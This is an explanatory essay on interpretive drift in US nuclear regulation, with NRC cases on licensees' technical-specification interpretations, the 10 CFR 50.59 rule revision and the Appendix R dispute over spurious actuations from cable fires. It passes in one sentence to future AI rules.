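# How written interpretations of safety rules drift from their original intent and escape review

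## Rules, interpretations and exceptions

Technical safety rules are the binding requirements that governments place on hazardous industries such as nuclear power, chemical manufacture and construction. A legislature or regulator writes them for a whole industry, so the people who run a particular plant have to work out what the rules require of them day to day. They do this largely through additional documents. Regulators and trade bodies publish guidance, which describes ways to meet a requirement or, when it comes from the regulator, may explain how the regulator reads it. Anyone in the system may write an interpretation, a statement of what a requirement means in a given situation. A regulator may also grant an exception, which is permission not to meet the requirement as written. Over decades, these documents can come to govern daily practice more closely than the rules themselves. Developers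 of advanced AI models, and the legislatures that regulate them, have begun to write rules that will also need guidance, interpretations and exceptions.

### One rule, two readings

A hypothetical power plant has the rule "Keep the cable-room fire door closed except while work is in progress." A shift supervisor takes this to mean that the door may stand open only while somebody is in the room to shut it if a fire starts, so it must be closed when the crew goes home. The maintenance planner reads "in progress" as she would on a schedule, where a job is in progress from the day it opens until the day it closes. The crew has run hoses through the doorway for a two-day job, so she concludes that the door can stay open overnight. Both are acting in good faith, and the wording allows both readings. Whoever wrote the rule probably never considered a job lasting more than one day.

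Tighter drafting would settle this question but raise others, such as whether a guard in the corridor would satisfy a rule that required a person in the room.

Real disputes can be about the meaning of a single word. Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, describes one at the Salem Unit 2 reactor in New Jersey (*Hierarchy of Nuclear Regulatory Requirements*, 2014). The plant had to test a charcoal filter after 750 hours of ventilation, and workers found that the system had run for 988 hours since the last test. A manager argued that 988 hours is after 750 hours, so the plant had broken no rule. The licensing engineer replied that the plant normally tested before 750 hours, which would break the rule as the manager read it. The manager called the early tests conservative. His colleagues outvoted him, and the company reported the failure to test on time.

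Suppose the planner asks the plant's engineers about the fire door, and one of them replies in a one-line memo that work is in progress until the job closes. That memo is an interpretation. If the plant had asked the regulator to let the door stand open for a month, with a guard walking past every hour, and the regulator had agreed, that would have been an exception. The hourly guard would be a compensatory measure, a temporary substitute for the missing protection. The door is open either way, but whoever grants an exception concedes that the plant is not meeting the rule, while the author of an interpretation maintains that it is.

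### The layers of text in US nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's nuclear power plants. The company that holds a plant's licence is the licensee. *The Nuclear Regulatory Process* (2007), a primer for new staff written by the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, sets out the hierarchy of texts between the NRC and the licensee. The outline below adds the plant's own procedures at the bottom.

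| Text | Who writes it | Does it bind the licensee? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute, such as the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Congress | Yes, and it limits what the NRC may require |
| Regulation | NRC staff draft it; the commissioners adopt it after public comment | Yes |
| Order | The commissioners, NRC staff or a licensing board | Yes |
| Licence, including technical specifications | The licensee proposes terms; the NRC approves and issues them | Yes |
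| Regulatory guide | NRC staff | No, unless the licensee commits to it or a regulation cites it |
| Standard review plan | NRC staff, for their own reviewers | No |
| Bulletin or generic letter | NRC staff, after review by an internal committee | It cannot set requirements, but the NRC can demand a written answer |
| Inspection manual | NRC staff, for inspectors | No |
| Industry guidance and standards | Trade bodies and engineering societies | No, unless the licensee commits to them or a regulation cites them |
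| Plant procedures | The licensee | NRC regulations require workers to use them on safety systems |

Technical specifications are the operating limits and required actions in a reactor's licence, derived from the plant's safety analysis. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, gives the example of an analysis that assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, which leads to a licence limit of the same figure. The NRC at first approved these specifications plant by plant. According to the manual, their content and the way licensees and inspectors interpreted them varied greatly as a result, and in the 1970s the agency began to issue standard versions.

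A plant's licensing basis consists of all the texts that apply to it, the licensee's written commitments, and the approved analyses. An NRC ranking puts legally binding "obligations" at the top, and a licensee generally cannot change one without the agency's prior approval. According to Lochbaum, a licensee that wants an exception usually submits a justification, and the NRC allows the departure if it finds that it does not unduly reduce safety margins.

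The distinction between binding and non-binding text is less clear at a plant than on paper. Lochbaum (2016), in *On the Same (Nuclear) Pages*, explains that a regulatory guide is initially advice but becomes a requirement for an owner who commits to it as the way of complying with a regulation. Industry standards become binding in the same way. The Nuclear Energy Institute adds that one NRC regulation cites three regulatory guides, which makes them requirements for everyone. A licensee can still propose another method if it can persuade the NRC that the method is as good, but following the staff's published interpretation will often be cheaper.

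When the same question of interpretation keeps coming up in reviews of different plants, NRC staff write their answer down as a "branch technical position", instructing reviewers to treat the matter the same way from then on. This makes reviews more consistent, but it also applies the answer to plants where the facts may differ from those at the plant where the question arose.

In principle, the NRC's general counsel can settle what a regulation means. Under a clause that appears in 33 places in the agency's regulations, an interpretation by an officer or employee binds the commissioners only if the general counsel issues it in writing or the commissioners have specifically authorised it. The general counsel's office had issued four such opinions by 1999 and has issued none since, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional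 Sunset Dates* (2026). The NRC (2025) has given the clause an expiry date of 8 January 2027, partly because it doubts that a general counsel can bind the commissioners on a question of law. The NRC (2026) confirmed the change in January, and the government's online text of the clause, the eCFR's *Interpretations*, still showed that date in June. Licensees therefore rely almost entirely on interpretations that do not bind the Commission.

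Much of this structure may soon change. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page proposal that the NRC issued in July 2026 under a presidential order for a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that he wanted more optional pathways in the rules themselves and criticised exemptions as inefficient and unpredictable.

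### Interpretation without consultation

Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives copy) normally requires a US federal agency to publish a proposed regulation, take comments from anyone interested, and include a concise statement of basis and purpose with the final text. The agency must also normally allow thirty days before a new regulation takes effect. The same section exempts "interpretative rules" and general statements of policy, which an agency may issue without consulting the public or waiting thirty days.

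An interpretation can change what happens in practice without adding a duty to the rulebook. In the fire door example, if a regulator announces that work is in progress until the job closes, doors that used to close at night now stay open. This weakens the usual defence of the exemption, which is that an interpretation only explains an existing duty on which the public has already had its chance to comment. The law professor William Jordan writes in *Rulemaking* that the exemption takes the vast majority of agency statements out of notice and comment. *Public Participation in the Adoption of Interpretive Rules and Policy Statements*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that the public needs some influence over these texts and proposes consultation after adoption as a compromise. Courts have tried in several ways to separate interpretation from new law.

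The NRC consults more widely than the statute requires. It publishes draft generic letters for comment and sometimes does the same with the summaries in which it clarifies its regulations, though the Nuclear Energy Institute notes that it does not do so for information notices. Lochbaum credits the circulation of drafts with giving the agency and its licensees a common understanding of what a regulatory guide contains. That seems fair for guides, but it does not apply to an answer in a letter to one plant, an interpretation an inspector relies on in a report, or the memo about the door.

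The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947), written to explain the new statute to agencies, treats interpretative rules as exempt from the whole procedure, including the statement of basis and purpose. An agency that skips consultation therefore has no duty under the section to record why it chose its reading.

### What interpretive drift is

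Five years after the memo, the plant starts an eight-month cable replacement. A new planner finds the memo in the file and leaves the door open throughout. Inspectors ask for the basis, somebody shows them the memo, and they move on. Nobody has amended the rule or decided that the cable room can go without a closed door for that long.

This is interpretive drift, a growing gap between what a text was written to do and how people apply it, when nobody has decided to change it. It differs from an open violation, in which a worker who knows the rule props the door open with a chair. It also differs from a deliberate change of policy. If the regulator concludes that sprinklers make the door unnecessary and amends the rule, the decision may be bad, but somebody made it and can be asked for the reasons.

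Two better-known ideas are closer to interpretive drift. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used "normalization of deviance" to describe how NASA's engineers and managers came to accept, over successive flights, behaviour in the Space Shuttle's hardware that they had once taken as a warning. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a scholar of organisations and former US Army officer, used "practical drift" to describe how working practice slowly separates from written procedure as each group adapts the procedure to its daily tasks. Both terms refer to changes in what people do and tolerate, whereas interpretive drift is a change in what people take the text to mean.

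An auditor can detect practice that has drifted from a procedure by comparing the two. But if people's interpretation of it has drifted, practice still matches the text as everyone on site now understands it, and the plant passes its audit. Lochbaum gives a version of this warning when he writes that inspectors cannot stop at checking that work followed an approved procedure, because the procedure may itself violate a requirement.

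Informal habits and written interpretations can overlap. A crew may fall into a habit first and get the memo that justifies it afterwards. Vaughan's case has elements of both, because the people in her account largely followed NASA's formal procedures while they widened what they would accept.

### Finding out what a text was for

Showing that an interpretation has drifted requires evidence of the text's original intent, which here means its purpose and scope when it was written, as shown in records from the time. For a US regulation, the natural place to look is the preamble that the agency publishes with it. The Nuclear Energy Institute says NRC preambles usually contain the rule's history and underlying intent, and often the agency's view of how to read the wording. As early as 1947, the Department of Justice expected courts and the public to use such statements to interpret rules. It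 also told agencies that the statements could be short and general, so a preamble may well not address details such as work that runs overnight.

Technical specifications have a companion volume, the Bases, which gives the reasoning behind each limit. The NRC's training manual tells students always to consult the Bases before reaching a conclusion, but it notes that they can change without a licence amendment if the change raises no unreviewed safety question. Anyone looking for a limit's original intent therefore needs the edition from the year the limit was set.

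Internal memoranda can show which situations a rule's drafters had in mind, though a memo may record one engineer's opinion rather than the agency's. For an interpretation, the most useful record is often the question it answered. Morgan Lewis observes that requests to the NRC's general counsel generally arise from specific facts, and that the answers depend on them. "Yes, the door may stay open overnight" is a sensible reply to a question about a two-day job with hoses through the doorway. If the question is missing from the file, the reply reads as a general permission.

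Knowing a rule's purpose can settle a case that its wording leaves open. Lochbaum recalls a plant whose procedure prohibited applying a certain epoxy coating to equipment inside containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. Workers unbolted a component, carried it outside, coated it and bolted it back in. This complied with the wording, but the ban existed because the epoxy could react harmfully with fluid that certain accidents release inside containment, and the component posed that risk wherever it had been coated. The plant corrected the mistake before the reactor restarted.

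A serious objection to all this is that intent may be unknowable. Sometimes the record doesn't include it. When the NRC reviewed its own clause on binding interpretations in 2025, it reported that neither the proposed nor the final rules had explained why the clause was there. Even a full record may not reveal a single purpose. An NRC regulation passes through staff drafts, internal committees and public comments to a vote of up to five commissioners, who can agree on a sentence for different reasons. And if nobody foresaw the eight-month job, nobody had any intention about it.

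The intent behind a rule may also be mistaken. An old rule may be based on a test that better tests have since contradicted, and a later interpretation that departs from the original intent may be safer.

Both points count heavily against using original intent to measure what is safe, but they count less when the question is whether anybody decided the matter at all. The date and the work order are enough to show that the engineer's memo concerned a two-day job, so no one has to reconstruct what a commission intended. The complaint against drift is that nobody asked the engineering question of whether the room can go eight months without its door.

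Drift can also make a rule stricter. One inspector takes a "closed" door to mean a latched one. A colleague at another plant takes it to mean locked, and a few years later a third inspector cites a licensee because its door has no alarm. Some of these steps may add protection, while others may only add cost or slow people escaping a fire. Again, nobody has weighed the change. A licensee has a financial reason to contest a stricter reading and little reason to report a looser one. Looser readings therefore probably last longer before anyone objects, though a company that depends on its regulator's goodwill may also tolerate a stricter one for years.

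## How reactor operators interpreted their own licences

Many US nuclear plants have kept files of documents much like the memo about the fire door. Licensees wrote them to explain the technical specifications in their licences to the staff who had to follow those specifications. The NRC did not help write these interpretations or approve them, and in 1997 it warned its inspectors, and then the licensees, about the contents of some.

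### Limits, actions and deadlines

A typical technical specification begins with a limiting condition for operation, which states what equipment must work, or what limits a measurement must stay within, while the reactor is in a given state. If the plant fails to meet this condition, operators look up the required action for that failure and the time allowed to complete it. They can avoid the required action by repairing the equipment before the time runs out.

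The NRC's *Technical Specification Interpretation and Operability Determination* (2012) includes an incident at the River Bend reactor in Louisiana among its examples for inspectors. A faulty valve upset the flow of water that pumps drive through the reactor core. The licence gave operators one hour to cut power below 77.6 percent and two hours to shut down the affected pumping loop. They applied only a different condition in the same specification, which gave them 12 hours to shut down the whole plant. The valve was back in service after about four and a half hours, and the reactor had run at full power throughout. The NRC found a violation because the one-hour action had applied all along.

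Much depends on how operators interpret the word "operable". Equipment is operable when it can perform its specified safety functions and the power, cooling water, lubrication and controls it needs can perform their supporting functions. People can still disagree about particular faults. For example, if a pump's automatic start has failed but an operator could start it by hand, someone on shift has to decide whether the pump is still operable, possibly with only an hour to act. The NRC generally expects them to treat it as inoperable. If a written interpretation is already on file, the shift doesn't have to debate the question, and different shifts will treat the same fault alike.

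In its February 1997 guidance to inspectors, *Licensee Technical Specifications Interpretations*, the NRC accepted that many licensees wrote interpretations to help staff understand the requirements. Plants with older specifications typically had more of them. Many plants that had converted to the improved standard version had none, so unclear drafting probably created much of the need for interpretations.

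### What the NRC told its inspectors

Under the February 1997 guidance, a licensee's interpretation has no legal authority over how the plant operates and must never change the wording, meaning or intent of a requirement. The NRC did not forbid such interpretations, but it encouraged licensees who wanted a reading formally recognised to use one of three other routes. They could apply for a licence amendment to change the wording, add a clarification to the Bases after checking whether that change itself needed NRC approval, or ask the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which oversees reactor licences, for a written interpretation of the requirement's intent.

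One of the guidance's two examples of bad practice involves a specification for the safety valves on a plant's main steam lines, which release steam when pressure climbs too high. With some of those valves out of service, the plant can shed less heat, so operators had to lower the setpoint, the power level at which the reactor automatically shuts down. The reactor system's supplier then found that the setpoints in the licence were non-conservative, meaning they erred on the unsafe side, by as much as 31 percent of rated power. The licensee wrote an interpretation containing new setpoints.

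The NRC objected to the licensee putting the corrected setpoints in an interpretation, even though using them made sense for safety. An interpretation cannot override a licence, so the old setpoints remained the legal limit, and the licensee could withdraw the new ones as easily as it had issued them. The agency also hadn't checked the new setpoints. According to the NRC, the licensee should have applied for a licence amendment, and a plant that finds such an error should restrict its operations as appropriate until it receives the amendment or can take some other acceptable action.

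In the second example, an NRC inspector had signed a licensee's interpretations, which made it look as though the agency had approved them. The guidance warns inspectors that any involvement outside the three routes is not endorsement, and it bars them from taking part in a licensee's approval process. Yet it also encourages them to read the interpretations that bear on an inspection and to check each for conflict with the specification's wording or intent. An inspector who reads an interpretation and raises no objection has not approved it, but the plant's staff may well remember the visit as approval, even if the inspector signed nothing.

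In November the NRC sent every reactor licensee an information notice on the matter. *Licensee Technical Specifications Interpretations* (1997) repeats that the agency does not review or concur in licensees' written interpretations. Any checking therefore depended on the licensee's own procedures and on what an inspector happened to notice.

### When the licence is wrong

The steam valve case is part of a wider problem. NRC regulations require each limiting condition to set at least the minimum performance needed for safe operation, but a later analysis sometimes shows that the figure in the licence is too lax. Licensees usually respond with an administrative control, an internal instruction to operators to keep to a stricter figure. The NRC's *Dispositioning of Technical Specifications That Are Insufficient to Assure Plant Safety* (1998), a letter to all reactor licensees, says that most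 of those who found such errors promptly applied for a licence amendment, but others delayed or decided that the internal instruction made an amendment unnecessary.

One licensee found that the minimum water level in its ultimate heat sink, the body of water that carries away heat in an emergency, might not provide enough cooling for all the emergency equipment. It told operators to keep the level higher and drafted an amendment request, but then reasoned that the request could wait while staff prepared for an outage, because the instruction was in place. It never reported the problem, and the NRC found out after the instruction had been in force for about a year. At another plant, changes in the fuel and in a monitoring system meant that a licence limit might no longer prevent fuel damage if a control rod was withdrawn by mistake. That licensee added a "clarification" to the specification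 and other documents, and left it there until the NRC began asking questions.

The licensees had a reasonable defence for not amending their licences, since their operators were already keeping to the safer, higher water level and the change would have had no immediate effect. An amendment might have mattered later, because an internal instruction lasts only as long as the plant's staff remember why they need it. A successor who wanted more flexibility could correctly point out that the licence allowed the lower level. The NRC accepted administrative controls as a short-term correction and said it would consider enforcement against licensees who left the licence uncorrected.

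That letter remained in use for 22 years. The NRC's *Licensee Actions to Address Nonconservative Technical Specifications* (2020) announced its replacement, Regulatory Guide 1.239, which endorses a guide by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). In 2018 the NRC staff had proposed to endorse an earlier edition with exceptions and clarifications. NEI revised the text to address them, and the staff then endorsed it without reservations.

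### The 2012 inspection sample

In 2012, fifteen years after the first warnings, the NRC again addressed how licensees interpreted their specifications. Its document was an "operating experience smart sample", a set of recent problems that inspectors may use to decide what to look at. Two of its examples show interpretations going wrong in different ways.

At the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, a switchboard that feeds emergency equipment could draw power from either of two offsite circuits. Workers disconnected the breaker for one circuit to do maintenance, so neither an automatic system nor an operator could transfer the switchboard between circuits. The specification required the licensee to declare the affected circuit inoperable and begin the required action, but it did not. The licensee had earlier changed the Bases to permit this breaker arrangement without applying for a licence amendment.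 According to the NRC, the licensee's evaluation of that change was inadequate because it failed to show that an amendment was necessary.

Limerick had used one of the routes the NRC recommended in 1997. The Bases are supposed to explain a limit, but in this case they had changed it. An auditor who compared the maintenance work with the current Bases would have found no discrepancy.

The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts had just finished a routine test of its control rods when the system that shows their positions failed. The specification required operators to declare every rod without a position reading inoperable and insert it fully into the core within three hours. The licensee believed this duty would not begin until the next test was due, at the end of a 24-hour interval. It had confused how often the plant must check the equipment with how long it may run after finding the equipment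 broken. The NRC called this an improper interpretation and a violation. Unlike Limerick's written interpretation, Pilgrim's seems to have been an assumption, which is harder for a reviewer to find before something fails.

The NRC reported "numerous instances" of licensees misapplying their technical specifications, and thought that a growing number might be reading them in a non-conservative way. The evidence for a trend is weak. Inspection findings had risen since 2007 in two categories, systematic decision-making and conservative assumptions, but both cover far more than technical specifications. Findings may also have risen because inspectors had begun to look harder. The agency picked the examples to illustrate the problem and let inspectors decide whether to use the sample at all, so nobody can calculate from it what share of readings were wrong, or whether that share was rising.

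It does establish that misreadings continued long after 1997 and at more than one or two badly run plants. For example, it names five plants that had connected a tank of emergency cooling water to a purification system not built to withstand earthquakes. They did this while the reactor was at power and had not evaluated what would happen if that system failed. The NRC described this as common practice at a number of plants. When several companies share a reading, each can cite the others as evidence that it is normal.

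### Which changes need permission

Limerick misapplied 10 CFR 50.59, a regulation dating from 1962 that determines when a licensee may change its plant without asking the NRC first. It covers the plant and procedures as described in the licensee's safety analysis report, the account of the design and possible accidents on which the NRC based the licence. A licensee could make a change without NRC approval unless it altered the technical specifications or involved an "unreviewed safety question". One test for such a question was whether the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction already evaluated in the report "may be increased". The licensee applied the test itself, and could wait up to two years to report a change that it judged not to involve such a question.

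Licensees had to establish that a change was safe before they applied the test in 10 CFR 50.59, which was never meant to decide that question. Hugh Thompson, then the NRC's acting head of operations, stressed this to the commissioners. *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997) describes how far the staff and the industry had come to differ over when the agency was entitled to review a change.

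In 1989 the industry had issued its own guide to the rule, NSAC-125, which departed from the rule's wording in two places. On probability, it allowed a licensee to disregard a change so small or so uncertain that nobody could reasonably conclude that the probability had increased. On consequences, which in this rule means radiation doses, it allowed the calculated dose to exceed the figure in the safety analysis report as long as it stayed within the limit that NRC staff had specifically accepted when they reviewed the plant. For example, if the report gave a dose of 20 rem for some accident and the staff had accepted up to 75, a modification that raised the dose to 40 would not count as an increase under NSAC-125, although it plainly was one under the rule's wording.

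For this reason the staff never endorsed the guide, but many licensees built their programmes on it and the staff did not try to stop them. Thompson called the guide's process generally sound and reported that inspectors had seen better evaluations since licensees began to use it. The disagreement might have continued quietly, but in 1995 the NRC recognised that Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut, had been refuelling in a way that its safety analysis did not cover. The agency then reviewed how licensees were using 50.59 generally. After the review, the staff took the position that licensees needed NRC approval for any increase, however slight, and also when there was any doubt about whether there had been one. Licensees who followed the industry's guidance on consequences could face enforcement action.

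On probability, the industry's reading had a decent claim to the rule's original intent. Thompson's paper concedes that when the rule was new, regulatory staff generally thought of accident probabilities in broad classes such as "frequent" and "infrequent". A negligible increase could not have affected a decision to license a plant, and under past practice would not have raised an unreviewed safety question. The text of the rule, however, supported the NRC staff of 1997, who held that it left them no choice but to reject the industry's reading.

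The industry had a weaker case on doses. The safety analysis report gave an actual number for comparison. The staff had usually based their acceptance on separate calculations with different assumptions, so a licensee could not simply compare its own result with the staff's limit.

### How the 1999 revision settled it

According to a later NRC account, the commissioners directed the staff in March 1998 to amend the rule so that licensees could make changes involving only "minimal increases" without prior approval. The proposal drew comments from 60 organisations and individuals. A few commenters thought a new rule was unnecessary and wanted the NRC to endorse NEI 96-07, the lightly revised successor to NSAC-125, as a way of complying with the existing rule. That would have left the words "may be increased" in the regulation while the NRC officially accepted a reading that contradicted them.

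The commissioners changed the rule's wording instead. Under the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), a licensee needs approval if a change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of a malfunction or the consequences of either. The commissioners quoted the industry's sentence about increases too small or uncertain to establish, and accepted that a licensee who follows it meets the new test. They also agreed with commenters that, for malfunctions, the new wording permits more than the industry's guide did. They wrote that a strict reading of the old wording had burdened the industry "with no clear safety benefits".

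On doses the rule moved only part of the way. Some commenters wanted licensees to be free to go right up to the regulatory limit. The NRC refused, because it wanted the chance to check a licensee's work before a large change took effect. It set a sliding allowance instead. If *D* is the dose already calculated for an accident and *L* the regulatory limit, a change may add at most

0.1 × (*L* − *D*)

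without approval, and the new total may not exceed the guideline for that accident in the NRC's standard review plan. For a fuel-handling accident *L* is 300 rem to the thyroid and the guideline is 75. A plant at 50 rem may add up to 25, so it can go to 70 without asking. A plant at 25 rem may add 27.5, so it cannot go to 65, even though it would end up with a lower dose than the first plant. Near the limit almost nothing is left. If the calculated dose to control room operators is 4 rem against a limit of 5, the allowance is a tenth of a rem.

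Under the revision, a licensee could not avoid these limits simply by first adopting a more favourable calculation method so that its modification no longer raised the calculated dose. The new rule has a separate test for changes in method, and a change in the method of calculating doses requires NRC review even if the resulting increase is tiny.

So the rule did move towards industry practice, almost completely on probability and by a measured amount on doses. The industry saw it that way. NEI's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), the final draft of a guide to the new rule, describes its contents as "a refinement of longstanding industry practice" and traces much of them to NSAC-125. NEI had an interest in presenting the new rule as a continuation of existing practice, but the NRC told its inspectors that the revision gave licensees "some limited flexibility beyond" the old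 rule.

The NRC argued that its dose limits and design requirements are conservative enough to absorb a minimal increase. That is a good reason for the new threshold, but it does not show that every change licensees had made under NSAC-125 was harmless. The agency put the question to public comment and gave reasons for its decision, ten years after the industry had started working to a different threshold. The eCFR's text of the rule still contained the phrase "more than a minimal increase" in July 2026.

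## "Any one spurious actuation": a sentence about fire damage to reactor cables

Licensees also have to interpret the NRC's published explanations of its rules. In 1986 the agency answered a question about what a plant should expect when fire damages its electric cables, and the reply contained the words "any one spurious actuation". The industry later cited that reply to defend an assumption that most plants had made in their fire analyses. According to the NRC, the reply concerned only a backup shutdown system and did not apply to most of the cables in dispute.

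### How a fire can open a valve

A control cable holds several insulated wires, or conductors, inside one jacket. Some carry current all the time. Others, such as those leading to the coil that starts a valve's motor, carry current only when an operator turns a switch. If fire destroys the insulation, a live conductor can touch one that leads to a coil, which engineers call a hot short. The valve then opens as if an operator had turned the switch. This kind of unwanted equipment operation is called a spurious actuation. Fire can also break a conductor or short it to ground, and then the valve may not move when operators need it.

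The NRC wrote its fire rules after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks ignited some cables, and the fire burned for seven hours. It impaired the reactor's cooling systems and prevented operators from monitoring the reactor normally, according to *Oversight and Status of Implementing a Risk-Informed Approach to Fire Safety* (2012), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The fire and later tests showed that damage to a circuit can operate equipment as well as disable it, according to *Joint Assessment of Cable Damage and Quantification of Effects from Fire* (Subudhi, 2017), a report for the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body.

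### What Appendix R requires

In 1980 the NRC issued Appendix R, a set of fire regulations for plants that were operating before 1979. Reactors have duplicate sets of safety equipment, called trains, so that one can do the job if another fails. Under section III.G, one train of the systems needed for hot shutdown must remain free of fire damage. In hot shutdown the chain reaction has stopped, but the reactor is still hot and needs cooling.

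Keeping one train undamaged is harder when the cables of both trains run through the same part of a building. Section III.G.2 gives the licensee three ways to protect one of them:

- a barrier that withstands fire for three hours;
- a gap of 20 feet with nothing combustible in it, plus fire detectors and automatic suppression such as sprinklers;
- a barrier that withstands fire for one hour, plus detectors and automatic suppression.

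The section also covers other circuits whose failure could keep the train from operating or make it malfunction, and it lists "hot shorts, open circuits, or shorts to ground" as the failures to guard against. It does not specify how many such failures a licensee should expect in one fire.

None of the three methods is practical in some rooms, such as the control room and the cable spreading room, where the cables of many systems come together. For these rooms, section III.G.3 lets the licensee provide an alternative or dedicated shutdown system that does not depend on anything in the room, so that operators can shut down the reactor from elsewhere. Section III.L sets out what that system must achieve, including keeping enough coolant in the reactor. Appendix R does not cover later plants, but their licences contain similar conditions.

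### The reply to Question 5.3.10

People disagreed from the beginning about how to analyse circuit failures. The NRC first mentioned spurious operation to licensees in a 1981 generic letter, and according to Subudhi the misunderstandings persisted. The agency held regional workshops in 1984 and then published its answers to common questions as Generic Letter 86-10.

An NRC committee had thought new guidance "neither needed nor appropriate", because the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland had implemented the rule by diligently reading Appendix R and other staff documents. The committee wanted to gather the existing guidance into a single letter, and the letter it outlined looks much like what became 86-10. In 86-10, the NRC staff told licensees that the letter described acceptable methods and that they would consider others on their merits. They also gave the letter precedence over any earlier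 guidance that conflicted with it, so it was the obvious place to look for an answer.

In reply to Question 5.3.10, the staff wrote that a plant's ability to shut down safely should not suffer from "any one spurious actuation or signal resulting from a fire in any plant area". The staff explained in the NRC's *Proposed Generic Communication; Post-Fire Safe-Shutdown Circuit Analysis Spurious Actuations* (2005), a draft of another generic letter, that the question was about section III.L, which covers alternative shutdown systems.

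According to an internal memorandum of February 1997, the reply was meant to give engineers a basis for sizing the alternative system, including how large a pump to install and how much electrical power it would need. If a valve opens and coolant escapes, the pump has to replace what is lost, so its required size depends on how many valves the designer assumes will open. Assuming that one valve opens gives the designer a definite case to work from, but it isn't a forecast of how many would open in a real fire.

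### Two meanings of "one at a time"

Both the NRC and the industry came to describe spurious actuations as happening "one-at-a-time", but neither the regulations nor the guidance on fire protection defined the phrase. Some licensees took it to mean that they had to consider only one spurious actuation per fire (the "single-actuation reading"). Others accepted that a fire could cause several, but assumed that operators would have time to correct each one before the next occurred (the "sequential reading").

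In March 1997 Samuel Collins, a senior NRC official, wrote to NEI to restate the staff's position that licensees must consider multiple spurious actuations. NEI replied on 30 May that licensees should analyse each possible effect of a single hot short separately, without adding up the consequences, citing the reply to Question 5.3.10 as one reason. It wrote that any other interpretation would require "complex and costly analysis" for a "very small safety benefit". The NRC staff later objected that NEI had offered no assessment of what several failures together could do.

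NEI could cite the NRC's own safety evaluations, the reports in which its staff approve a plant's arrangements. The NRC conceded in 2005 that these had accepted both the single-actuation and the sequential reading for specific situations at specific plants. It added that most plants' licensing bases assumed spurious actuations would occur one at a time, an assumption licensees had not hidden from the regulator.

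### What the record supports

The NRC's explanation of the 1986 sentence's purpose is more convincing. The sentence answered a question about alternative shutdown, and in 1982 an NRC official had written to the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey that the alternative requirements were "not deemed to be equivalent" to protection under III.G.2. A limit that makes sense for the fallback system would not automatically apply to the main protection, and the wording of III.G.2 does not include a limit of one failure.

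The NRC's evidence has weaknesses, though. The memorandum about pump sizes was written eleven years after the reply, when the agency was about to restate its position to the industry. The sentence itself also refers to a fire "in any plant area", so someone who read it without the question could easily take it as a general rule for the whole plant.

The industry has a stronger argument about what happened afterwards. NRC reviewers had approved analyses that used the disputed assumptions, and the agency admitted in 2005 that it had never defined how many actuations a licensee must consider. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which operates Browns Ferry, also found the phrase "one-at-a-time" in a draft NRC report, which told analysts to consider spurious actuations occurring sequentially as a fire progresses. The NRC staff answered in *Staff Resolution of Public Comments on the Draft Generic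 Letter* that this did not mean licensees could consider only sequential actuations. The draft can be read that way, but most engineers would probably not read it that way at first.

Still, approval of one plant's arrangements does not establish what the rule means for other plants, and many licensees had no such approval. In a draft of the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Post Fire Safe Shutdown Circuit Analysis* (2008), the industry acknowledged that many of its long-held interpretations were "not documented in a manner that indicated a clear NRC acceptance". This looks like interpretive drift in which the regulator took part. Licensees applied a sentence about sizing one system to the protection of others, and NRC reviewers sometimes agreed, but nobody had decided that the whole industry could safely assume one failure at a time.

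Several companies made the more basic objection that a fire behaves the same way whichever section of Appendix R applies to a room. If one actuation is a reasonable assumption for a fire in the cable spreading room, they asked, why not elsewhere? The NRC staff replied that III.G.2 is the first line of defence and III.G.3 a fallback for plants that cannot meet it. This explains why the legal standards differ, but not why cables would behave differently. The objection is arguably at least as good an argument against the one-actuation limit for alternative shutdown as it is for extending that limit.

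### Two valves and one cable

A hypothetical plant keeps emergency cooling water in a tank. A drain pipe from the tank has two closed valves in series, so the water drains only if both open. The conductors that control both valves run through the same cable.

Under the single-actuation reading, the engineer assumes that fire opens only one valve, A or B. The other valve still holds the water, so she concludes that the cable needs no protection. Under the sequential reading, she assumes that operators will close the first valve before the second one opens, and reaches the same conclusion. To see that the tank could empty, she would have to analyze the case in which both valves are open at once.

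Suppose that a fire has damaged the cable and each valve has a 30 percent chance of opening. All numbers in this example are illustrative. If the two failures are independent, the chance that both valves open is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. But the conductors lie side by side in the same fire, and the hot conductor that touches one may well touch the other. If valve B opens in 80 percent of the cases where valve A does, the chance that both open and the water is lost is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percent. The ratio between the two results grows when each failure is less likely, as the last column shows.

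| Assumption about the two valves | Chance that both open if each has a 30% chance | Chance that both open if each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Only one can open in a fire | 0 | 0 |
| They fail independently | 9% | 0.25% |
| If one opens, the other follows 80% of the time | 24% | 4% |

In the last column, linking the failures makes the loss of water 16 times as likely. An engineer who treats a double failure as too rare to matter is usually multiplying small probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are nearly independent.

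### The 2001 fire tests

When NEI wrote its letter in 1997, neither side had much evidence on how often fires cause several hot shorts. The NRC staff later admitted that this lack of information had made the rules hard to enforce. In 2001 EPRI and NEI burned cables under controlled conditions to gather that evidence. NRC staff and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, also took part, and Sandia monitored the cables electrically as they failed.

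The tests used alternating-current control circuits and most of the types of insulation, jackets and raceways (the trays and pipes that carry cables) common in nuclear plants. The experimenters varied the conditions to see which factors affected how a cable failed.

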